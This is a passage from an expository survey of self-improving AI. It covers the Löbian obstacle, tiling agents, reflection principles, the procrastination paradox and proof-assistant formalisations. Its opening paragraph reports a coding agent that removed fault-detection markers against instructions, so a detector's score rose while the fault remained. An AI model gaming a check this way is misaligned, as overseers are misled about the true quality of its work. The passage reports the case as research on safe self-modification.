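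One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another scored 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, against instructions. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer find it. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and saw this kind of cheating more often when they did not.

A Gödel machine might not have done better. If its utility function were the detector's score, it could have correctly proved that removing the markers increases utility, but the proof would not show that the score was the right thing to maximise. A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing, and it tests only a sample of tasks. With 200 tasks and a score of 50 per cent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is adequate for comparing coding agents but useless for detecting a failure that occurs once in a million uses.

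For safety, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and recorded every agent's ancestry, rather than relying on benchmark scores. Like the wrapper, these precautions do not depend on the agent's reasoning being right, but nobody had proved them sufficient.

Later systems have mostly changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by a measure defined over clades, where a clade is an agent and all its descendants. This is closer to the target theorem, in which a rewrite's value also depends on everything it leads to, but the measure is an approximation, not a proof. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

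According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Schmidhuber's machine can too, but it must prove the target theorem before making a change. Without that requirement, any safeguard in the editable code is only as secure as the markers were, so assurance has to come from parts the system cannot change.

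## What Löb's theorem forbids an agent to prove about its successors

A Gödel machine runs into the Löbian obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new program will later prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) isolated this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, using agents simple enough that the whole argument fits on a page.

### The derivation

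Each of their agents has a goal G and a theory T. For an action b, let Good(b) be the sentence "performing b either brings about G or changes nothing of importance". An agent performs b only after finding a proof of Good(b) in T.

One action open to an agent A₁ is to build a successor A₀ with the same goal, theory and rule. A₁ can read A₀'s program, but it should not have to work out each of A₀'s actions beforehand, because a successor that A₁ can predict in every detail is hardly an improvement. A₁ therefore needs a general argument that covers all the actions at once. Write Does(b) for "A₀ performs b". The natural argument has four lines:

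1. T ⊢ ∀b (Does(b) → □Good(b))
2. T ⊢ ∀b (□Good(b) → Good(b))
3. T ⊢ ∀b (Does(b) → Good(b))
4. T ⊢ Good(build A₀)

Line 1 describes the rule that A₀ follows, and A₁ can prove line 1 by examining A₀'s program. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Line 4 follows from line 3, assuming A₀ affects the world only through its actions.

Line 2 is the reflection principle for sentences about actions, and A₁ cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Good(b) → Good(b) for a particular b only if it proves Good(b). So if T proved line 2, it would also prove Good(b) for every b, including "flood the town", and the rule would no longer exclude any action. If T could also refute Good(flood the town), it would be inconsistent.

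Designers might add the missing principle as an axiom for all sentences φ, not only those about actions. Call the enlarged theory T′. If the axiom is about proofs in T, then T′ is sound whenever T is, and an agent that uses T′ can approve a successor that uses T. But the successor's theory is then weaker than its parent's. Hibbard writes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a line of such agents must have successively weaker theories.

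For parent and successor to use the same theory, the axiom has to be about proofs in T′ itself. Writing □′ for provability in T′, this gives

T′ ⊢ □′φ → φ for every φ.

With ⊥ in place of φ, Löb's theorem yields T′ ⊢ ⊥, so T′ is inconsistent. The next section describes theories that avoid this inconsistency by weakening the principle or changing its form.

### A shorter proof of Löb's theorem

The proof at the start built a self-referential sentence. A shorter proof assumes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ but T ⊬ φ, and let T* be T with ¬φ as an added axiom.

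- T* is consistent, because a contradiction from T and ¬φ would amount to a proof of φ in T.
- T* proves ¬□φ, since it has both ¬φ and □φ → φ.
- ¬□φ states that T does not prove φ. By the reasoning in the first step, which T can carry out, this is equivalent to the consistency of T*.

So T* is a consistent theory that proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Hence T ⊢ φ.

Substituting Good(b) for φ in the proof shows what is wrong with line 2. If T doesn't prove that an action b is good, then T with the extra axiom "b is not good" is consistent. If T also had line 2 for b, this enlarged theory could prove that T has no proof of Good(b), and therefore that the enlarged theory itself is consistent.

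The same problem arises when proof is replaced with knowledge or belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem holds for any operator that meets three conditions, provided the language contains self-referential sentences. For belief, the conditions are that the agent believes every theorem of its logic, believes what follows from its beliefs, and, when it believes something, believes that it believes it. Standard logics of knowledge add that whatever the agent knows is true. This is the reflection principle for every φ, so Löb's theorem makes every sentence provable. A common logic of belief adds only that the agent never believes a contradiction. This is the reflection principle for ⊥, so Löb's theorem makes ⊥ provable.

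### A controller that waits for proofs

For example, suppose the tank from the beginning, which can hold 100 litres, contains 40. Someone asks A₁ to add 30 more. A₁ finds a proof in T that 40 + 30 ≤ 100 and adds the water. It doesn't need the reflection principle to act on this theorem.

A₁ considers leaving the next request to a successor A₀. If the request is for r litres, A₀ searches for a proof in T that 40 + r ≤ 100. If it finds one, it adds the water. Otherwise it keeps searching and leaves the level unchanged. To approve A₀, A₁ has to prove in T that the level will be at most 100 whatever r is.

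Suppose r is 70. A₀ then overfills the tank exactly if T contains a proof of 110 ≤ 100. So A₁ needs

T ⊢ ¬□(110 ≤ 100).

T refutes 110 ≤ 100 by simple arithmetic, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so T proves that inequality exactly when T is inconsistent. A₁ therefore needs a proof in T that T is consistent, and no such proof exists if T is consistent. No other argument in T would help, because any proof in T that A₀ is safe would give a proof in T of T's consistency.

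Yet A₀ is safe if T is consistent, because it then never finds a proof of a false inequality and so never adds too much water. A slightly stronger theory, T with the axiom ¬□⊥, proves that A₀ is safe. T itself proves the safety of the original controller, which compares 40 + r with 100 directly and adds water in exactly the same cases as A₀. A₁ could find that proof and build the original controller instead.

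By Löb's theorem, A₁ cannot infer in T that A₀'s actions will be good from the fact that A₀ will have proofs in T that they are good. A₁ may still approve A₀ on other grounds. For instance, if A₀ also compared the numbers before adding any water, A₁ could use that comparison to prove in T that A₀ is safe, without relying on A₀'s search for proofs.

If a successor performs every action it can prove good, there are no other grounds, because Does(b) is then equivalent to □Good(b) and line 3 is the same as line 2. Most successors would be more selective, since they also have to choose among the actions they have proved good. But a rule for choosing helps A₁ only if T can prove that the rule excludes bad actions.

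### How this differs from undecidability

People often think the obstacle is that some safe programs have no proof of safety. The machine-learning researcher who proposed the submartingale rule seems to have understood it this way. He suggested accepting a modification only if it comes with a proof of safety, and added that rejecting safe modifications that lack proofs did not seem very restrictive.

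Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the obstacle, replied that the research started from this proposal and had never been an attempt to get around undecidability. The proposal is attractive because its designer can reason, "This program changes itself only when it has a proof that the change is safe, so its later versions will be safe." Fallenstein considered this good reasoning. But a program that reasons in T cannot reason this way in T about a successor that follows the same rule, because the inference from "has a proof" to "is safe" is line 2.

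The designer can make the inference because she trusts T, so she is reasoning in something stronger than T. Fallenstein wanted the program to be able to reason in the same way. Suppose a first system builds a second, and so on up to the millionth. The designer who approves the first system cannot examine the millionth, which will rest on design principles that no one yet understands. She has to infer its safety from how it came about, arguing that each system builds only safe successors because its predecessor built only systems that do so. The first system is not much cleverer than its designers, so it needs the same argument when it approves the second.

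This explains why the obstacle could matter even if every useful modification had a proof of safety, but it doesn't show that real systems will face the obstacle. Fallenstein could describe simple logical agents that face it, but not a general AI acting in the real world that does, because nobody knew how to write one. The argument that real systems would face it depended on the view that a self-improving system would need something close to formal proof for most of its changes, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that.

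### Does a finite universe remove the obstacle?

Hibbard argues that the obstacle comes from using theories about infinitely many numbers, which no agent in our universe needs. Drawing on Seth Lloyd's work, he estimates that the universe can be in at most 2^(10^124) different states over the next trillion years. A theory about agents and their surroundings can therefore have a finite domain, with elements d₀, d₁, …, d_m. In such a theory, "for all x" is shorthand for a long conjunction:

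∀x φ(x) ↔ φ(d₀) ∧ φ(d₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(d_m)

Replacing every quantifier in this way turns any statement into a calculation with "true" and "false", so the theory is complete, decidable and consistent. It can't express its own consistency, because that is a statement about all proofs and the domain has only finitely many numbers to encode them. Hibbard concludes that neither Gödel's second theorem nor the Löbian obstacle applies.

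He is right that such a theory is consistent, but he shows this by ordinary mathematics from outside the theory, whereas A₁ is supposed to reason inside it. If the theory cannot express its own consistency, A₁ can't state in general that whatever A₀ proves is true. A₁ might instead expand the quantifiers into clauses and calculate whether A₀ is safe, but a single quantifier over all states could produce 2^(10^124) clauses, and by the same estimate the universe can store only about 10^124 bits.

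Hibbard accepts that an agent may lack the resources for this calculation. It would then have to search for proofs, and would miss some truths. He considers this a different problem from Gödel's. But such an agent benefits from short, general arguments, and a version of Löb's theorem restricts these even when the proofs have limited length.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Let □ₖφ mean that T has a proof of φ with at most k characters. For any one sentence φ and any one limit k,

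T ⊢ □ₖφ → φ.

If there is a proof of φ within the limit, T proves φ. If there is none, T can prove this by checking every text of at most k characters. A₁ could therefore approve a successor with such a limit and finitely many possible actions by checking everything the successor might prove. But with an alphabet of 100 characters and a limit of only 1,000 characters, A₁ would have to check more than 10^2000 texts.

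A₁ would prefer one argument that works for every limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed what such an argument would imply. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In its simplest form, his theorem is:

if T ⊢ ∀k (□ₖp(k) → p(k)), then for some number m, T ⊢ ∀k > m p(k).

The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while keeping account of lengths. Let g(k) be (log k)², which for large k is much more than any fixed multiple of log k and much less than k. The diagonal construction gives a formula ψ with

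T ⊢ ∀k (ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k))).

The remaining steps, all of them inside T and for large k, are these:

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. T can then also prove that such a proof exists, by checking it.
2. Combining these two proofs by means of the equivalence gives a proof of p(k). If checking a proof is not too costly, the result has fewer than k characters.
3. So □ₖp(k) holds, and by the hypothesis of the theorem p(k) holds too.
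4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if □_g(k) ψ(k), then p(k). By the equivalence, this is ψ(k).
5. The argument so far has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and by step 4 p(k) follows.

Critch estimated, but did not prove, that the work of checking a proof inside T grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for a theory that extends Peano arithmetic. The weaker bound is enough because the argument only checks very short proofs, and (log k)^32 is less than k once k is large enough. The researchers verified their version of the theorem with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the bound took up about 96,000 of the 159,000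 lines.

To apply this to A₁, let p(k) be the statement "40 litres plus 100 + k litres is at most 100 litres", which is always false. Consider successors that search proofs of up to k characters, each given a request for 100 + k litres. Suppose T had a single argument, covering all of these successors, that p(k) is true if it has a proof within the limit. T would then prove the false statement p(k) for every large k, so a consistent T has no such argument, even though every one of these successors halts.

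The theorem can also help programs cooperate. Critch considers a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise betrays its opponent. When two copies meet, each seems to wait for the other, and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer or the reasoning wrong at first. Let p(k) now be "the two copies cooperate". The programs' text makes □ₖp(k) → p(k) provable for all k, so by the theorem they cooperate when k is large.

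### The cost of trust at a fixed limit

Critch's theorem concerns arguments that cover all limits, so Hibbard could answer that an actual agent has only one limit. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. T proves Con(n) for each particular n, so A₁'s task is no longer impossible, but the proof it needs gets longer as n grows. Pudlák (2016) recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) in T has at least n^ε characters, where ε is a positive number that depends on T. For many theories, including Peano arithmetic, the length of the shortest proof is also at most polynomial in n.

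The lower bound is high compared with the length of the statement, which is only about log n characters. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that the bound implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved its consistency in general, substituting n would give a proof of each Con(n) in about log n characters, which is less than n^ε for large n.

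For some theories and proof systems, the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least about n/(log n)² characters and at most a fixed multiple of n. So if A₀ considers only proofs of up to n characters, T does prove that A₀ never overfills the tank, but A₁ may need a proof nearly as long as that limit. These bounds leave open whether A₁ could find the proof within the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the outcomes of several games between programs to similar questions about proof length, which they leave open.

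An agent may need much longer proofs to trust a successor that uses a stronger theory. Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is a theory T such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of the shortest proof in S that T proves no contradiction within n characters. He thinks this holds for any T that proves S is consistent. A proof of the conjecture would show that P ≠ NP, so one is unlikely to come soon.

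All these results are about theories that contain arithmetic, and they don't contradict Hibbard's claims about finite domains. They apply to an agent that lacks the computing resources for his calculation and instead reasons about proofs in general. In a finite universe, such an agent can in principle justify trusting a successor, but the length of the justification grows with the length of the successor's reasoning.

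### Ready-made engineering solutions

The machine-learning researcher also suggested using existing methods for verifying programs instead of developing a new branch of logic. One can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and draw an arrow from one piece to another whenever some state in the first might lead to some state in the second. The arrows include every transition that can happen, though they may also include some that never happen. If no path of arrows leads from the starting piece to a forbidden one, the program is safe, and a computer can quickly check for such a path.

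For the ordinary tank controller, two pieces are enough, one for levels up to 100 litres and one for levels above that. No arrow leads from the lower piece to the upper one. A₁ can carry out this check in T without the reflection principle, because it analyses what the controller does, not what the controller can prove.

The method becomes less helpful if A₀ may install further programs, because the arrows then have to allow for everything those programs might do. If A₀ may install any program that comes with a proof of safety in T, A₁ needs the reflection principle to rule out harmful ones, as the proof for the wrapper did under the same rule. Checking the arrows does not supply that principle. A₁ can avoid needing it by restricting A₀ to a class of programs that T already proves safe. The researcher thought this restriction acceptable, because a system can choose successors that are easy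 to analyse, and such methods have worked on fairly complex software. Fallenstein doubted that the methods would extend to distant successors with unfamiliar designs. They disagreed about how many useful improvements would fit into a class that someone has to define in advance, and Löb's theorem doesn't settle that question.

Another participant in the discussion imagined an AI that bakes cakes in a box containing a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes every plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may rewrite its own code, including the module, if the module approves. Would the module have to reject even a change that replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one?

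It would not, if it only has to compare the two versions. T can prove that both routines return the same list for every input, and therefore that the new program makes the same decisions as the old one, apart from speed. This shows that the new program is as safe as the old one, but not that the old one is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule requires a proof that building the successor is good, so A₁ may be unable to approve even an exact copy of itself, because T proves that the copy will do whatever A₁ would do without proving that those actions are good.

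A designer could therefore relax the rule and let the agent accept any change that provably leaves its decisions the same. This would allow the faster sorting routine but not a better planning method, because that method is meant to reach different decisions, and the agent would have to approve them before seeing the proofs they will rest on.

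## Logics in which an agent can trust its own kind of reasoning

To approve a successor whose decisions it has not foreseen, an agent needs some version of line 2 in the derivation, □Good(b) → Good(b). In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how a parent's reasoning can stay reliable even when its successors are far more intelligent. Logicians have proposed repairs that give parent and successor different theories, weaken the principle, or change the logic around it. An ideal repair would let an agent approve a successor that reasons in a theory as strong as its own, without letting it approve bad successors.

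### Theories in descending order

The simplest repair gives each agent a stronger theory than its successor's. Write □[S]φ for the statement that theory S proves φ. Start with an ordinary theory T₀, such as Peano arithmetic, and form each further theory by adding the reflection principle for the one before:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ together with □[Tₙ]φ → φ, for every φ.

If T₀ is sound, so are all the others. Suppose that the first of five agents reasons in T₄ and that each later agent uses the next theory down:

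| Generation | Theory | Reflection principles it proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₄ | for T₃, T₂, T₁ and T₀ |
| 2 | T₃ | for T₂, T₁ and T₀ |
| 3 | T₂ | for T₁ and T₀ |
| 4 | T₁ | for T₀ |
| 5 | T₀ | none of these |

Each of the first four agents can approve the next using the four-line argument, because line 2 is now about a weaker theory. The fifth can still act on proofs about particular actions, but it can't approve a sixth agent that also acts on proofs in T₀.

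The later agents can also prove fewer theorems. Suppose the program described earlier, which opens a safe if it finds a contradiction, searches the proofs in T₂. The first two agents can prove that this program never opens the safe. The third can't, by Gödel's second theorem, and neither can the fourth and fifth, whose theories are weaker still.

Fallenstein and Soares worked this out for an agent with two parts. A "suggester", which nobody has to trust, proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a fallback action, such as doing nothing. The other part checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback action if it isn't. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches T₀, which Fallenstein and Soares did not find particularly satisfactory.

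They also found a second difficulty for the Gödel machine, which keeps its current software by default. The machine's theory can't prove its own consistency. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept a faulty proof for any rewrite, which could happen to be the best possible one. So the machine can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than keeping its current software.

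A designer could start with a larger number. An agent that rewrites itself a thousand times a second for a trillion years makes about 3 × 10²² rewrites, so T_N with N = 10²³ would last that long, and the theory takes only a few lines to describe. One of the technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, raised the same possibility. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that such finite approaches help in a sense but miss the underlying problem. He was looking for the gap in existing models of reasoning that the obstacle reveals, and had no actual arithmetical agents that needed a value of N. That is a good reason to continue the research. But a countdown too long to run out is already a serious answer to the claim that no self-improving agent is provably safe.

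Turing and Feferman extended series of this kind beyond all the finite stages. An agent can then put off choosing the length of the countdown, but any descent from an infinite stage still ends after finitely many steps.

### The procrastination paradox

Parent and successor could instead share a theory that includes its own reflection principle, but that theory would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example in which the inconsistency leads to a plainly bad decision.

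An agent has to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press or wait. Waiting changes nothing, so the same program faces the same situation at the next step. The agent waits if its suggester supplies a proof in T that the agent will eventually press the button. Otherwise it presses at once. Let P be the statement "this program, started in this situation, eventually presses the button".

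1. T ⊢ P ∨ □P. Either the agent presses now, which makes P true, or it has a proof of P.
2. T ⊢ □P → P, by the reflection principle.
3. T ⊢ P, from lines 1 and 2.

If the suggester finds this proof, the agent waits. The next step is identical, so the agent waits again, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares compare the agent to a person who always plans to do a piece of work later. The informal argument assumes only that the agent trusts its later self enough, and they report that an approach based on probabilities fails in the same way.

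An ordinary sound theory T leads to the right decision here. Suppose the suggester finds a proof whenever one exists. If T proved P, the agent would wait forever and P would be false, so T, being sound, does not prove P. The agent therefore presses the button, and P is true but unprovable, like Gödel's sentence G. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how an ordinary theory avoids the procrastination paradox, so anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring back the paradox.

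### A series that never runs out

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each of which proves that the next is consistent. An agent that starts with S₀ can therefore keep approving successors without running out of theories.

One can build such a sequence using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let Sₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. Each theory's definition refers to the next theory, which is legitimate for the same reason that a program can obtain its own text. Assume that ZFC is consistent.

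- For each n, Peano arithmetic can check the numbers up to n and find no contradiction. So Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.
- Let Z be ZFC with the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, Z is consistent. In Z one can argue that some smallest number k codes a contradiction. The axiom added to S_k is then trivially true, so S_k is sound. That makes the axiom of the theory before it true as well, and so on down to S₀. The theories after S_k are sound for the same reason as S_k. So Z proves that every Sₙ is consistent.
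- If some Sₙ were in fact inconsistent, Z could prove that too, by retracing the contradiction, and Z would be inconsistent. So every Sₙ really is consistent. The added axioms are therefore true, and every Sₙ is sound.

As with the tank's specification, consistency is enough for the reflection principle to hold for statements of the form "for all ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check each ψ(ℓ). Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". They show that comparisons of total reward can also take this form if rewards are bounded and later ones count for less, because beyond some time the remaining rewards can hardly change the total.

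Sₙ₊₁ is weaker than Sₙ because it can't prove its own consistency. But every theory in the sequence contains Peano arithmetic and lets an agent approve one more successor. However, the principle covers prohibitions but not duties without a deadline. "The agent eventually presses the button" does not have the required form, so the paradox does not arise.

This restriction is unavoidable. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an infinite series proves the next one sound for all statements, the theories have only nonstandard models. Their axioms hold only in structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones.

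The button example shows why. Suppose agent n reasons in the nth theory of such a series and presses the button unless it has a proof that a later agent will. The nth theory proves that agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof that a later agent will, and that the conclusion of any such proof is true. In both cases some agent after n presses the button, so agent n has its proof and waits. The same argument applies to every n, so nobody presses the button and every theory in the series has proved something false.

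Such a series may still be consistent. The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* mentions one, Marcello's Waterfall, which is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, and a modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, which avoids it.

### Parametric polymorphism

Parametric polymorphism, which its developers later renamed model polymorphism, lets all generations keep the same theory. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, explain it with an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file. The problem is fairly easy if every version must keep the original replacement mechanism. The mechanism checks that its own code is unchanged and that the new version comes with a proof of safety up to the next replacement. The designers then need to establish only once that the checker is correct and its logic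 sound. The difficulty returns when a new version may also change the replacement mechanism.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The theory is higher-order logic, HOL for short, in which one can quantify over sets and functions as well as over numbers. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. These are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory, if consistent, can't prove that they exist. Each one supplies a model of HOL, which is a structure in which everything HOL proves is true. The initial version v₀ installs a new version v only if it receives a proof in HOL of

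∀t (L(t) → Safe(t, v)).

Fallenstein and Kumar obtain a reflection principle with a small discount:

if HOL proves ∀t (L(t) → Safe(t, v)), then ∀t (L(t+1) → Safe(t, v)).

HOL proves this principle, because the extra cardinal supplies a model in which L(t) holds. The verification of v₀ then goes as follows.

1. Show directly that v₀ behaves safely until it replaces itself, which gives Safe(0, v₀).
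2. Assume L(t+1). Any v that v₀ installs comes with the required proof, so Safe(t, v) holds by the reflection principle.
3. The move from v₀ to v uses up one update, so Safe(t+1, v₀) holds.
4. Hence HOL proves ∀t (L(t) → Safe(t, v₀)).

The last line has exactly the form that v₀ requires of v, so v and its successors may use the same theory and the same rule. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because trusting a successor requires one more cardinal, while the successor has to be safe for one fewer update.

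The method also avoids endless postponement. To justify waiting, the agent with the button would have to prove, for every t, that some version of itself will press the button within t updates. If the present version waits, this is false for t = 0, so no sound theory proves it.

Of the constructions so far, this one comes closest to letting an agent approve an equally strong successor, but it has two limitations. The property has to make sense update by update, which excludes goals without a deadline. The designers also have to assume L(t) for every t to conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that L(t) holds for every t in a model constructed from a Mahlo cardinal. The existence of such a cardinal is a still stronger assumption, though not an uncommon one in set theory. Most engineers have never had to consider it, and a proof that a file stays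 intact would not otherwise need an assumption of this kind.

### Building it in a theorem prover

Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that she thought researchers who looked only at the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. So she and Ramana Kumar implemented the reflection principle in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in HOL and helps people write them.

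Kumar and others had already described HOL inside HOL4 and proved that whatever this inner copy proves is true in all its models. They had not connected truth in a model to truth in HOL4 itself. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that takes a statement of the outer logic, constructs its inner counterpart and proves that the two agree in a suitable model. Given a strongly inaccessible cardinal, the outer statement is therefore true if the inner one is provable. The software can produce such a theorem for any statement that doesn't mention the large cardinal, even a false one. If the statement is false, the theorem implies that its inner counterpart has no proof. The software consists of about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proofs.

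The main unforeseen difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism. One definition in HOL, such as the definition of a list, can apply to objects of many types, and the software had to keep all the instances apart in the inner copy. Fallenstein and Kumar then extended the work to the discounted principle with L(t), but left an actual self-modifying, self-verifying system to future work.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of MIRI's research from eight academics. According to Open Philanthropy, only one of them reviewed this paper, because it was hard to find people with the right background. The reviewer considered it technically impressive and thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

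In the passages that Soares reproduces, the reviewer also observed that the paper contains no case study, so the approach might fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict. The reviewer added that a self-updating program would need an executable checker for proofs in the inner logic, and that nobody seemed to have written one. The reviewer placed the project in the "high-risk-high-reward quadrant". Soares agreed with this overview and said that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL itself needed development.

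Open Philanthropy's advisers questioned the relevance of the work. One expected that agents would not face the obstacle if they reasoned with probabilities and used the kinds of evidence people have about their own reliability. Soares also thought this was likely, but wanted a formal account of such reasoning.

The follow-on project placed agents in a simple simulated world called Botworld. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), drawing on an interview with Kumar, reports that his team tried to prove a theorem there about several steps of self-reflection. Kumar called it a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what the proof would take, but he did not claim that they had completed it. The reflection principle has therefore been machine-checked, but this project did not produce a machine-checked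 agent that uses it.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies to theories with enough arithmetic, so another option is to use a theory with less. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency, in a restricted sense. The best known of them can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two numbers have a product. It can still prove individual products, such as 6 × 7 = 42.

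The missing statement matters because multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, while adding it to itself lengthens it by at most one digit. A proof about proofs has a much longer code than the proofs it is about, and without multiplication the theory can't show that such long codes always exist. The usual arguments for Gödel's and Löb's theorems then fail.

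Willard could add the "for all" theorems of Peano arithmetic, suitably worded, to his theories, so they are not weak in every respect. But they prove their own consistency only for proofs that use no intermediate lemmas. Removing the lemmas from an ordinary proof can make it enormously longer.

In the tank example, A₁ needed to know only that T proves no false inequality, so an agent using one of Willard's theories could probably approve an equally strong successor there. For other statements, it would have to turn a counterexample into a proof, and it may be unable to show that such a long proof exists. Gaining self-trust this way would also make it hard for the agent to verify much ordinary software, because it often couldn't prove that a computation with a long output finishes.

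### Consistency as a list of statements

Sergei Artemov keeps Peano arithmetic as it is and disputes what a consistency proof has to establish. Let C(n) be the statement that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Gödel's theorem concerns the single sentence ∀n C(n). Artemov instead reads consistency as the list C(0), C(1), C(2), ..., a reading he attributes to David Hilbert. He counts the list as proved if some procedure turns each n into a proof of C(n) in Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic proves that the procedure always works. Both conditions hold, so in this sense Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.

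Weaver gives a short argument, which goes back to Feferman, for the underlying fact that

T ⊢ ∀n □C(n).

The argument in T has two cases. If n does not code a proof of a contradiction, a finite check proves C(n). If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including C(n). Artemov's own procedure is more informative because it works by arguing that every line of the given proof is true. But neither version gives T ⊢ ∀n C(n). Weaver uses the example to show that no consistent theory of this kind can always pass from "T proves each instance" to "every instance is true".

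An agent that has to approve a successor in advance needs that step. With Artemov's procedure, A₁ could wait for A₀ to produce a proof and then show that it does not end in a contradiction. But A₁ could also check the proof line by line and accept its conclusion without any consistency proof. Artemov may be right about what Hilbert wanted, but his result doesn't let an agent approve an equally strong successor whose proofs it hasn't seen.

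### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver changes both the logic and the rule for acting. He starts with an agent M that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence φ. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. M can't conclude that φ is true without going through the proof, although it knows how that check will turn out.

Letting M act on □φ as well as on φ would be enough for this case. But M might prove φ ∨ □φ without proving either half, or prove ∀n □φ(n) when its rule requires ∀n φ(n). Weaver wanted one rule that covers all these cases.

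He adds a predicate Assert(φ), which means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting φ. His axioms include

- φ → Assert(φ);
- Assert(φ → ψ) → (Assert(φ) → Assert(ψ));
- ∀n Assert(φ(n)) ↔ Assert(∀n φ(n)).

He leaves out Assert(φ) → φ, because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on it. He also drops the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so one can't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. Without these principles, even a sentence L equivalent to ¬Assert(L) produces no contradiction. The axioms refute L, but they don't allow the further step to ¬Assert(L).

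One more axiom declares the other axioms assertible. By going through a proof line by line, the theory can then show that each of its own theorems is assertible:

□φ → Assert(φ).

The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the system can't infer from this that it is consistent. Under Weaver's "box rule", whenever φ permits an action, so does Assert(φ). M can then act on its assistant's report, and the rule also gives the right result in the two harder cases.

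The box rule would be dangerous if falsehoods were assertible. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. Consistency is not enough, because if the underlying theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves Assert(0 = 1).

A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant that reports theorems. Weaver's preferred way out is to let the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. He also offers a construction for successors that do act. Let Γ state that the goal is achieved, and let Assertᵏ(Γ) stand for Assert applied k times. The first agent may act if it proves that the action leads to Assertᵏ(Γ) with k = κ₁. The second uses κ₂ instead,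 and so on, where

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, …

The first agent knows that the second will act only if it has proved that its action leads to Γ with κ₂ assertions in front. Such a proof makes the claim assertible, which adds one more assertion. This gives the κ₁ assertions that the first agent's rule requires. All the agents reason in the same theory.

No ordinary numbers satisfy these equations, because a sequence of whole numbers can't decrease forever without going below zero. The theory is still consistent, since any contradiction would use only finitely many of the equations. Weaver calls the reasoning nonstandard and doubts that the problem as currently posed has a standard solution. The construction lets an agent approve an equally strong successor, but the approval gives little assurance, because the construction also seems open to procrastination. The second agent might activate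 a third, which might activate a fourth, and the argument doesn't guarantee that any of them will achieve the goal.

### Giving up introspection

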